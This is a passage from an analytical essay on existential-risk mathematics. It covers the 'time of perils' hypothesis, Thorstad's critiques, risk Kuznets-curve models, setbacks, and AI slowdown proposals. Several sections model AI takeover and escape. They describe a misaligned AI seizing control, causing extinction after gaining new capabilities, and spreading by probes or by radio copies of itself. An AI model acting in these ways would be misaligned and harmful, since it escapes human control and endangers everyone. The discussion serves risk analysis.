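He considers several ways the value of each century might grow. If the present century is worth v, the nth century is worth nv and the risk per century is a constant r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r instead of fv. If the value grows with the square of n, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The value might also grow with the cube of n, for instance if humanity spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v with linear growth, 4.5v with quadratic growth and 60.5v with cubic growth. At 0.2% per century, the figures are 50v, about 50,000v and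 about 75 million v.

Growth raises the value of reducing risk now, but mostly in worlds that are already fairly safe. It also makes the end state matter more. If the dangerous period is short, cutting the risk that remains afterward to a tenth multiplies the value of reducing risk now by about 100 with linear growth, 1,000 with quadratic growth and 10,000 with cubic growth.

Exponential growth in value can make the expected value infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough. Thorstad thinks such growth cannot continue forever. World income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that a person with a million times as much money is a million times better off.

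The value might instead grow quickly and then level off at a ceiling. Muñoz Morán's model for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, includes this case, called logistic growth. The model works in years instead of centuries so that it can handle actions with short-lived effects. It still assumes that nothing of value follows extinction and that actions reduce risk by a fraction.

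In one worked example, the risk is 20% over the coming century and 0.01% a year after that, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

The next table gives the value of a much smaller action, which reduces the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is again one year of the present world.

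| Path of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

An end to the danger multiplies the value of reducing risk now by about 18 if the world's value stays constant, and by more than 160,000 if it grows cubically. A second dangerous period later reduces that value by less than a fifth. The gradual decline in risk adds surprisingly little value because, with Muñoz Morán's settings, it is so slow that humanity's expected survival time is only slightly longer than under constant risk.

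If there is only one dangerous period, a reduction in risk that lasts fifty years is about ten times as valuable as one that lasts five. Extending it from fifty years to 500 only doubles its value or slightly more, because most of the danger has passed by then.

These results also depend on the model's floor on risk, which never drops below one in 10,000 a year after the dangerous period. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that a civilisation at that level has about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving another million years, however long it has already lasted. Muñoz Morán agreed that a much lower floor might be more realistic, but had no strong intuition about it and noted that little data supported any of the settings. By Thorstad's formula, lowering the floor to one in a million a year would increase the 0.0089 in the table roughly a hundredfold.

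Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite in all these cases if the risk levels off above zero. The proof does not cover a risk that falls exponentially to zero. On a path like Ord's, where humanity has a 90% chance of lasting forever, the expected value is unbounded unless there are physical limits on it.

### Cumulative and per-century risk

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. He assumed that Earth would hold a billion people at any time for another billion years and that each would live for a century, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives in expectation.

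Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction is much larger than it sounds. The calculation works only for the risk over the whole billion years, because humanity must survive all of them to secure all the lives. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting those ten million centuries at a constant risk, humanity would have to bring the risk per century below about two in a million, about a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% many pessimists assume. Thorstad adds that people today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but can do very little about the risk a million years from now.

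The value of reducing risk now depends on the end state. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% per century, lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ in this century only saves about 50 lives in expectation. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this century, the same reduction saves about 100,000. If it falls to one in ten billion per year, the reduction saves about 95 million, which is close to Bostrom's figure. So the objection succeeds if the risk stays constant, but mostly fails if the risk was going to become extremely low anyway, without people today having to control it.

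Cumulative risk is the right measure of whether a state is safe enough to last, even though it poorly reflects what a single action achieves.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, ten billion people would be alive throughout the next million years. On one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the programme costs between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad points out that this leaves out every other way humanity could die out. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and if the programme works for only one century, it is between $35,000 and $100,000. By his estimate, good global health charities save a year of life for around $100.

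His correction depends on the background risk staying high. If the risk stays high for only two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, the programme that works for only one century costs about $35 to $100 by his method. The safer end state makes the same programme a thousand times as cost-effective.

### How surprising a permanent fall would be

In Thorstad's model, reducing risk becomes extremely valuable only if the risk soon falls by a factor of thousands and stays low. He thinks people should not assume such a fall without a good argument. Pessimists believe the present risk is high because new technology can be so destructive. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

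Some readers objected to an earlier version of the argument, which Thorstad (2022) published in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. They argued that humanity's long survival suggests the risk used to be low, so anyone who accepts that it is now 20% per century must already accept that something very unusual has happened. The risk could then stay high or fall again, and staying high is not obviously the more natural guess. People who survive being shot at usually go back to being about as safe as they were before, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-five chance of death repeatedly for a long time.

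That is a fair point, but it only partly supports the hypothesis. If risk returned to its old level, it would be about one in a million a year, which is the bottom row of Thorstad's table. The larger values further down the second table require humanity to become much safer than it has ever been, and the comparison with ordinary dangers gives little reason to expect that. Risk also has to fall soon. A risk that drifts up and down, or drops only after forty centuries, would fit the long safe past just as well. And if large changes in risk are rare, the present level may last because another large change is unlikely.

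On the other hand, engineers often make machines thousands of times more reliable, so a large fall in risk is not absurd. General arguments like this seem too weak to justify odds of thousands to one in either direction. Most of the risk comes from technology, and it is hard to predict how it will change without looking at particular technologies.

### The assumptions behind an AI-led fall

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), written for Rethink Priorities, examines a version of the hypothesis in which misaligned AI is the main present danger and aligned AI would end the danger from every source. Humanity would then have a future so long and good that reducing existential risk now is overwhelmingly important.

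Bernard breaks this down into 18 premises. Six concern the present danger, including that somebody will deploy misaligned AI that seeks power and that no other catastrophe will end humanity first. Five concern the fall in risk, which requires aligned AI to be able to deal with all other existential risks, stop misaligned AI and remain aligned indefinitely. It also requires that bad actors never control the aligned AI and that no unknown danger arises that it cannot handle. The next five are about whether the future will be good, including for animals and digital minds. The last two are the moral claims that the value of the future is the sum of the good in it and that future lives do not count for much less than present ones.

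Rethink Priorities assigns no probability to any premise and describes the list as a brainstorming exercise. It still considers low credence in the whole case reasonable, because the case may need so many uncertain claims to all be true. Someone who relied on this case alone would have to be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%.

A long list of premises can make a case unlikely even if each premise is likely. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 15% chance of holding. At 75% each, the chance would be about 0.5%. These figures can mislead because the premises are not independent. For example, an AI that can stop every other existential risk can probably stop misaligned AI too. Rethink Priorities also accepts that some premises may be unnecessary and that the danger could end without AI.

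The low credence also covers more than whether the danger will end. Somebody could reject both moral premises, or expect a future full of suffering animals, and still think that existential risk will soon become very low. Only the five premises about the fall in risk bear directly on whether humanity reaches existential security. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the probability that all five hold would be about a third.

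### What a small credence does to expected value

A low credence in the time of perils hypothesis may still be enough to make reducing risk very valuable in expectation. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth

0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v

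That is 17 times its value if the hypothesis were certainly false. Even at a credence of about one in 1,600, the hypothesis contributes as much value as the alternative.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Rethink Priorities quotes, has made the same argument, but he thinks humanity has a much higher chance, more than 50%, of reaching a robustly safe state. He concludes that humanity's life expectancy is very long, "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%". For example, if humanity could expect to last a billion years once it was safe, a 50% chance of reaching safety would still give it an expected lifespan of about half a billion years.

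*Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, calls the version that relies on low credences the "nontrivial probability gambit". The gambit is to claim that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. This conclusion depends entirely on the 1%, which people may choose without much evidence because it sounds modest. For a precise claim about the next thousand centuries, 1% may be quite generous.

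If the later risk is one in 100 million a year, a credence of one in 100,000 in that end state contributes 0.16v, more than the 0.1v from a world where the danger never ends. Lower levels of risk allow even smaller credences to dominate. To prevent this, a person's credence has to fall at least as fast as the risk, so that an end state ten times as safe seems at least ten times less likely. Otherwise, what the person should do now will depend on the most extreme end states they can imagine. Philosophers call a willingness to act on such tiny probabilities "fanaticism", and many regard it as a reason to doubt that people should always maximise expected value.

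This criticism does not apply to Shulman's argument, which does not depend on tiny probabilities. But even with moderate credences, averaging the present risk and the value of the future separately can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 40% in every century, and a 50% chance that it is zero this century and 0.01% per century afterwards. The average present risk is 20%, and surviving this century is worth about 5,000v on average. A 10% cut in this century's risk therefore appears to be worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000v, or 100v. But the cut is worth only 0.1v in the dangerous world, because the risk stays high in every later century, and nothing in the safe world, which has no risk this century to cut, so its expected value is 0.05v.

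## What could bring the risk that low and keep it there

Anyone who assigns substantial probability to a very safe future needs to explain what could produce it. If the present risk is one in six per century, it has to fall about 1,700-fold just to reach Ord's estimate of the natural level, and then stay low. Proposed mechanisms include wiser institutions, growing wealth, a powerful AI or world authority that keeps order, and settling other planets.

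### Wiser institutions

In *The Precipice*, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its self-control. He describes "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and wisdom, which a whole society can have. A prudent and patient civilisation would look for the dangers of a technology before building it and be willing to wait for the results.

Virtues have a long-term effect only if they lead to lasting measures, such as treaties that stay in force, and those measures must reduce the risk by a large amount. Suppose the risk starts at one in six per century, and each century people add measures that cut all later risk by a tenth. The risk then takes about 70 centuries to fall to the natural level, and humanity has only a 17% chance of surviving forever, even if the cuts never stop. If people halve the risk each century instead, it takes about 11 centuries, and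 the chance is 70%.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that international institutions founded today, or their descendants, will still be at work in millions of years. He also doubts that wisdom would change people's priorities enough. He estimates that greater unity could raise the importance people give to risk reduction at most twentyfold, far short of 1,700-fold. Such a figure could come from a country with a twentieth of the world's population that counts only its own citizens' deaths and then begins to count everybody's. Its reason to prevent extinction would grow twentyfold, but it couldn't grow further in this way because everyone alive would already be counted.

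But unity also removes some dangers without anyone giving them a higher priority. Two countries that no longer fear each other have little use for nuclear arsenals and would scrap them to save money. Patience isn't subject to the limit either, since future people greatly outnumber those alive today. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 economic model, halving the rate at which a planner discounts the future roughly doubles the value the planner places on survival. Cutting that rate from 2% a year to 0.02% would therefore multiply the value by about a hundred.

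None of this shows that institutions will succeed, but anyone nearly certain that they will fail would need an argument too. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years.

Ord's other hope is that humanity will run out of dangerous things to invent. If only a limited number of technologies can destroy civilisation, the total risk from inventing them is finite. But the technologies would still exist afterwards. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous without any further discoveries, and making a known pathogen will probably get cheaper. An end to invention would give institutions the real advantage of a fixed list of dangers, but they would still have to bring those dangers under control.

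### Wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mechanism works even if people grow no wiser. As people get richer, they value a bigger house less and staying alive more, so they become willing to pay more for safety.

In the December 2024 version of their paper, the hazard rate h depends on the level of technology, A, and on a policy choice, x:

h = c × A^α × x^β

A also measures how much people could consume if they took no precautions. They consume a fraction x of this, so actual consumption is A × x, and they give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how fast technology raises the danger, β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it, and c is a constant.

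Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption instead, x falls to a half and the hazard halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Better technology can therefore lower the hazard without lowering consumption whenever β is greater than α, which the model assumes. Otherwise, people could prevent an eventual catastrophe only by reducing consumption to nothing.

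A planner who discounts the future then chooses x to maximise people's expected wellbeing. Early on, people are poor and the future looks less valuable, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Once sacrifices become worthwhile, x falls, and the hazard can fall too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

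Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. The planner's best policy leads to three different futures:

| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
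|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

The planner weighs the gain from consuming 1% more against the extra danger. When γ is above 1, that gain shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilisation approaches a fixed level. The planner therefore accepts less and less danger in exchange for the extra consumption. At γ = 1, the hazard falls just too slowly for the yearly risks to have a finite sum.

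Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, and assume that technology grows by 2% a year and that the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. They count years from 1949, which makes 2024 year 75, and choose c to give a hazard of 0.1% in that year. In this model, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then starts to fall, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever from 2024 onwards.

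That is far from existential security. Cumulative risk is finite, but the planner still accepts a 35% chance of catastrophe. The hazard also falls very slowly. With these settings it eventually declines by 0.4% a year, halving about every 173 years, and it would reach one in a million a year some 1,800 years after its peak. A century after the peak, people would be giving up roughly 70% of what they could consume, though they would still be getting richer by about 0.8% a year in the long run. Existing spending looks much smaller. Ord estimated that about $100 million a year was going specifically to reducing existential risk in 2020, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what society sacrifices, for instance through regulation.

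Growth also has to be fast enough. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the exponent would have to be above 5 for survival to be possible with these settings.

### Old technologies and new experiments

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the hazard from technologies that already exist state risk. This model includes only that kind of hazard, so faster growth reduces the total risk. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward in 2024 raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth forever makes catastrophe certain, however low the hazard is when growth stops.

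To include the risk from new experiments as well, which they call transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of technological progress, V, with an exponent ζ:

h = c × A^α × V^ζ × x^β

Advancing technology by one unit takes 1/V years, so if x stays the same, the risk per unit is proportional to V^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 0, there is only state risk, and going faster reduces the risk per unit. When ζ is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk, so speed makes no difference. When ζ is above 1, going faster increases the risk per unit because the same experiments are more dangerous when done in less time.

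The paper's conclusion has become more qualified. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that speeding up technology typically lowers the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe, except when policy fails badly or speed itself adds to the danger. In the December 2025 version, they instead look for the growth rate that minimises the risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and survival, so people face a trade-off between the two only above it.

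2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the reasoning from the new version. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk but lowers state risk. The best growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple case shows why. Let s be the yearly state risk and kV² the yearly transition risk. Crossing one unit of technology takes 1/V years, so it carries a risk of

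s/V + kV

which is lowest when V = √(s/k). At that speed the two risks are equal. If state risk falls to a quarter, the best speed halves. The speed reaches zero only if the present world is perfectly safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier studies for assuming exactly that.

2PM goes too far in taking all this as an argument against pausing technology, with the slogan that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. Pausing one dangerous field isn't stagnation, and the 2024 version says explicitly that its basic result concerns speeding up everything at once. It adds that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding or slowing all research.

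*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same split to AI. In its main scenario, AI development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which means a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Half of this comes from having systems at each level of capability and half from moving to the next level. If developers spent twice as long at each level and learned nothing in the extra time, the cumulative hazard would rise to 2.08 and the chance of survival would fall from 25% to 12.5%. But slower development also gives safety research more time, so whether it helps depends on how much people learn in that time.

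### Can wealth do the job?

According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis. But he rejects the argument because the model he examined treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. A factory's pollution grows in proportion to its output, but a single laboratory that works out how to build a deadly virus could put everyone at risk even if consumption doesn't rise.

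He was criticising Aschenbrenner's earlier model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, where the danger depends on producing consumption goods. In the later version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe it is robust to his criticism.

They are right that the danger no longer has to come from consumption, but part of the objection still applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. This assumption means that a society which devotes all its new capacity to safety can always more than offset the new danger. That is believable for pollution and perhaps for pandemics, since better detection and better vaccines get cheaper too. It is less clearly true for a discovery that anyone can copy and nobody can defend against. If enough discoveries are like that, a society can't make itself safe however rich it becomes.

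Thorstad also objects that real policy isn't optimal. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft similarly worried that competition between states might change the results. The simulation shows that competition could matter a great deal. If the planner gives survival only a twentieth of its proper weight, like the country that counts only its own citizens, the hazard peaks about a century later, at around 1.3% a year instead of 0.18%, and humanity has only a few percent chance of lasting forever.

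By the same calculation, Thorstad's twentyfold increase in the weight a society gives to survival would cut the hazard to about an eleventh of what it would otherwise be, once sacrifices have begun. Unity would therefore be well worth having, but existential security requires a much larger reduction, and the rest has to come from wealth over many centuries.

A commenter on the draft pointed out that the long-run benefits of growth may never materialise if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the later work, contains the related objection that hurrying over the hump in risk may be a mistake if humanity is still at its foot and the peak is very high. With pure state risk, the height of the peak doesn't matter, provided that humanity has to cross it anyway, because hurrying shortens the dangerous period. The objection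 works if people can lower the peak first by spending a larger share of their resources on safety while growth continues as before.

Estimates of the risk during a standstill also differ. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft took Ord's estimate of roughly 19% for human-caused catastrophes over the next hundred years, excluded technologies that don't exist yet, and got between 0.3% and 4%. The reply was that most of the 19% comes from future inventions, that today's rate might be only 1% per century, and that halting growth would then lower it to something like 0.8%. Both sides still put the risk of a standstill at around 1% per century. At 0.8%, humanity would have a 92% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 45% chance of lasting a hundred, so a standstill could provide a long respite but not security.

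### A guardian AI or a single authority

The fastest way to reduce many risks at once would be to build something powerful enough to control them. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligent AI with the right goals could deal with other existential risks, including those from later technologies. He therefore thinks it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before those technologies, since mastering them would not make AI safe.

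Ord's estimates imply a 10% existential risk from AI this century and about 7.4% from everything else. If safe AI came last, humanity would have an 83% chance of getting through both dangers. If safe AI came first and removed the other risks, the chance would be 90%.

Bostrom also coined "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. This could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Such a body would have no rival to race against and could prevent anyone from building a doomsday weapon. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI will end the danger, which leaves a large gap in his case because many people who expect the danger to end expect it for that reason.

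The mechanism replaces a risk that recurs every century with a single, very large one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work to take over the main decisions, partly because any firm that keeps slow human decision makers will lose to its competitors. They also expect power to become concentrated, because software can be copied perfectly to all available hardware, so a small lead may compound until one system dominates the rest. People can't correct a mistake after that, so the AI's goals have to be right on the first critical attempt. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to build such AI if the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero.

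An early period without catastrophe would not prove that the risk was low. In one future that Growiec and Prettner consider, a misaligned AI causes human extinction only after it learns something new or gains a new capability.

A human authority could misrule permanently. *AI acceleration* recounts that Ord calls this danger a "world in chains". The powers that let an authority stop every rogue laboratory also help it stop every opposition movement. If citizens can easily remove the authority, a faction might remove it too, which would end the protection.

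How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on what would happen otherwise. An authority that ended all other existential risk but had an even chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would look attractive if humanity otherwise faced a one-in-six risk every century, which would leave it only a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. The same authority would be a bad choice if humanity already had the 65% chance of lasting for ever found in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. People who are pessimistic about ordinary politics should therefore be more willing to accept a world government, though they might also expect it to be a bad one.

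The best answer to the danger of misrule is to make the authority narrow. It could inspect computing centres and laboratories without controlling the courts, the press or the schools. It also might not need to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* defends a ban on frontier AI development but rejects the choice between racing ahead and letting civilisation fade out on a single planet, arguing that there are other routes to an equally good future. A temporary authority is easier to accept than a permanent one, but some other mechanism has to keep the risk down after it ends.

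### Settling other planets

Spreading to other planets protects well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those disasters are already rare. In *The Precipice*, Ord is more cautious about larger dangers such as disease, war and tyranny, because a disaster of this kind on one planet makes one on the others somewhat more likely. A misaligned AI that destroys one settlement will probably destroy the others too.

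Let a be the risk per century that every settlement shares, and b the independent risk that each one faces by itself. With n settlements, the chance of losing everyone in a century is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b^n)

If all planets share Ord's 10% risk from AI, and the remaining 7.4% is very generously treated as independent between planets, a second self-sufficient planet reduces the total risk from 16.7% to 10.5%. A third brings it to about 10.04%, and even a thousand more can't bring it below 10%.

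Distance protects space settlers less from a hostile AI than from a virus. A virus needs a host, and a journey of several years gives people time to notice that the crew is ill. A hostile AI could travel in a small probe with no air, food or passengers, or send a copy of itself by radio to any computer that will run it, and the signal would arrive as soon as any warning could. Settlers also need very capable machines to build a base on an empty world, and an AI that seized those machines would have everything it needed.

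People in a settlement could refuse to run outside software and keep their computers separate. This would protect them against an AI that sends only messages. It would not help much against one that sends probes, unless the settlement could defend itself against a more intelligent attacker. Settlers might also leave before the AI exists and travel too fast for it to catch them, but they would have to stop somewhere, and the AI could search for them for millions of years.

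Space settlement would create some dangers too. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it, and governments many light years apart would find it hard to check what their neighbours were building.

The danger is also likely to arrive before space settlements can protect against it. A Mars colony that depends on spare parts from Earth would not long outlast Earth. If self-sufficient settlements take five centuries and the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity has about a 40% chance of surviving to finish them. Space settlement is best seen as a way to preserve safety already achieved by other means.

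### Going through the danger again

Any of these mechanisms can fail after it has begun to work, and a failure need not kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

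Even after humanity has safely developed advanced AI, a nuclear war or engineered pandemic might destroy the computers and kill the people who know how to align AI. The survivors' descendants would rebuild industry and then AI, and face the alignment problem a second time.

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe each time humanity passes through the danger. After a safe passage, let q be the chance of a setback that forces it to start again. The total risk, E, consists of failing at once or of succeeding, falling back and facing E again:

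E = p + (1 − p)qE

which gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

| Risk in each passage | No setbacks | 10% chance of a setback | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 18% | 29% | 67% |

Setbacks add little to the total unless they are quite likely. If p and q are both 10%, lowering p by one percentage point does ten times as much good as lowering q by one point.

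For some dangers, though, the indirect risk can be larger than the direct one. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about one in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that a war after the arrival of AI sets civilisation back, and a second passage through the acute risk period carries a 10% existential risk, war adds another 0.5%, five times Ord's figure.

The second passage might be more dangerous than the first. Hard drives decay, and much of what researchers know about alignment isn't written down. In the worst case, people would recover the ability to build powerful AI before the ability to make it safe. If the first passage carries a 5% risk, the second 20%, and the chance of a setback is 10%, the possibility of a second passage adds almost two percentage points to the original five. But survivors would know that an earlier civilisation had built such machines, and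 would have good reason to search its records. Archives on paper or microfilm would help them and cost very little.

Succeeding at alignment once is also some evidence that it is manageable. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy enough to succeed every time and a 10% chance that it is so hard it always fails. One success would show that it is easy, so repeating it with the same methods would add no risk. If each attempt instead depends on luck, a second attempt is as risky as the first. The truth is probably in between. For example, if the risk per attempt is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, one success lowers the average risk only from 10% to about 9.1%.

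One could define a safe passage as ending when people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, or only when the world also has sound global governance. Setbacks are much less likely after the second endpoint, because good governance would prevent most of the wars and pandemics that cause them. After the first, rival powers may still be arming themselves with superintelligent help, so a setback is a serious possibility.

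The choice of endpoint doesn't change the total risk if people apply it consistently. Suppose the risk until alignment is solved is 10%, and there is then a 10% chance of a setback before governance is sound. With the looser endpoint, p and q are both 10% and the total is 11%. With the stricter one, possible repetitions are part of the passage, so p is 11% and q is close to zero. Taking p from the stricter endpoint and q from the looser one counts the same setbacks twice and gives 12%.

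Governments might agree on sound controls before alignment is solved and use the time to work on its hardest parts. If those controls then collapsed, the danger would return at once, even without a war, a plague or any disruption to computers.

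## Which interventions qualify under which criterion

An intervention can end the acute risk period by one standard but not by another. Under the weakest standard, it only has to lower the risk for a while. Under a stricter one, it must bring the yearly risk down to a fixed low level and keep it there. Under the strictest, it must make the total risk over all future years small. Which intervention looks best depends heavily on the standard, as an example with invented numbers shows.

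### Three interventions at a yearly risk of 2%

Suppose existential risk is 2% a year and people can choose one of three interventions.

- A cuts the risk to 0.2% a year for 50 years, after which it returns to 2%.
- B holds the risk at 0.1% a year for ever.
- C cuts the risk to 1% a year at once, and from then on the risk halves every 20 years.

The table gives the chance of survival.

| Intervention | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
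|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% | 0.2% | near zero | 0 |
| A | 90% | 33% | 0.6% | near zero | 0 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0 |
| C | 79% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only C gives humanity any chance of lasting forever, but it is the worst of the three over the first 50 years. It overtakes A about seven years after A lapses, and B only after almost 290 years. A regulator with a fixed risk limit of 0.1% a year would approve B on the first day but would have to wait 66 years before approving C.

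Even C leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, which is not a small total risk. For a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, the annual risk would have to start at 0.37% instead of 1%, or halve every seven years instead of every twenty.

A's long-run value depends on what people do with the 50 years. Let q be the chance that they turn the time into lasting safety, with no further risk worth counting. A then gives humanity a 0.905 × q chance of lasting for ever, and C gives it 0.749. A is the better choice if

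q > 0.749 / 0.905 ≈ 0.83

That is a lot to achieve in 50 years, but people don't need perfect safety by the deadline. Suppose that when A ends, they can start reducing the risk themselves, halving it every 20 years. A then does as well as C if the risk starts at about 0.65% a year. If it starts at 0.1% a year, humanity has an 88% chance of surviving forever.

B allows much more time. People could leave the risk at 0.1% for 260 years, start halving it every 20 years after that, and still do as well as C. So an intervention that meets a weak criterion can be an excellent first step if somebody takes the next one in time.

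### Six proposals

The next table applies the three criteria to the main kinds of proposal. "Small total risk" means small over the whole future.

| Proposal | Temporary reduction | Fixed low yearly level | Small total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown of a year or two | Slight, unless research uses the time well | No | No |
| A treaty against superintelligence | Yes, if countries obey it | For AI only, while it lasts | Only if it ends in something safer |
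| Deterrence by sabotage | Yes, if nobody miscalculates | Doubtful | No |
| A pivotal act by a limited AI | Yes, if it succeeds | Only with permanent upkeep | No |
| AI tools for defence and coordination | Yes | Only if no danger escapes them | Only if defence keeps gaining |
| An aligned superintelligence | No, because the risk peaks at launch | Yes, if it stays aligned | Yes, if the launch risk is small |

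### An extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would coordinate worldwide. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if people use the time to advance alignment.

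The value of a slowdown depends almost entirely on how the time is used. Suppose a slowdown cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% for two years and achieved nothing else. Humanity's chance of reaching any later date would rise by less than a twentieth of its previous value. Research could raise that chance far more. At the pace of learning assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two years of safety work would reduce a yearly risk of 2% to about 0.26%. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have an 88% chance of surviving 50 years, but only about a 7% chance of surviving a thousand.

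It is doubtful that anyone will get two years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A longer slowdown therefore needs China's cooperation or a larger US lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call for a slowdown, but that President Trump rejected it and the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook".

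In November, Amodei quantified a first voluntary step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this was extremely inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop, and after the new offer he changed the 50 to 85.

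Even if each waiting period delayed progress by its full length, 26 frontier models would have to go through one to gain a single year. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and a small first step. To count as a respite of even a few years, the slowdown would need much longer waits that every leading developer observes.

### A treaty with conditions for ending it

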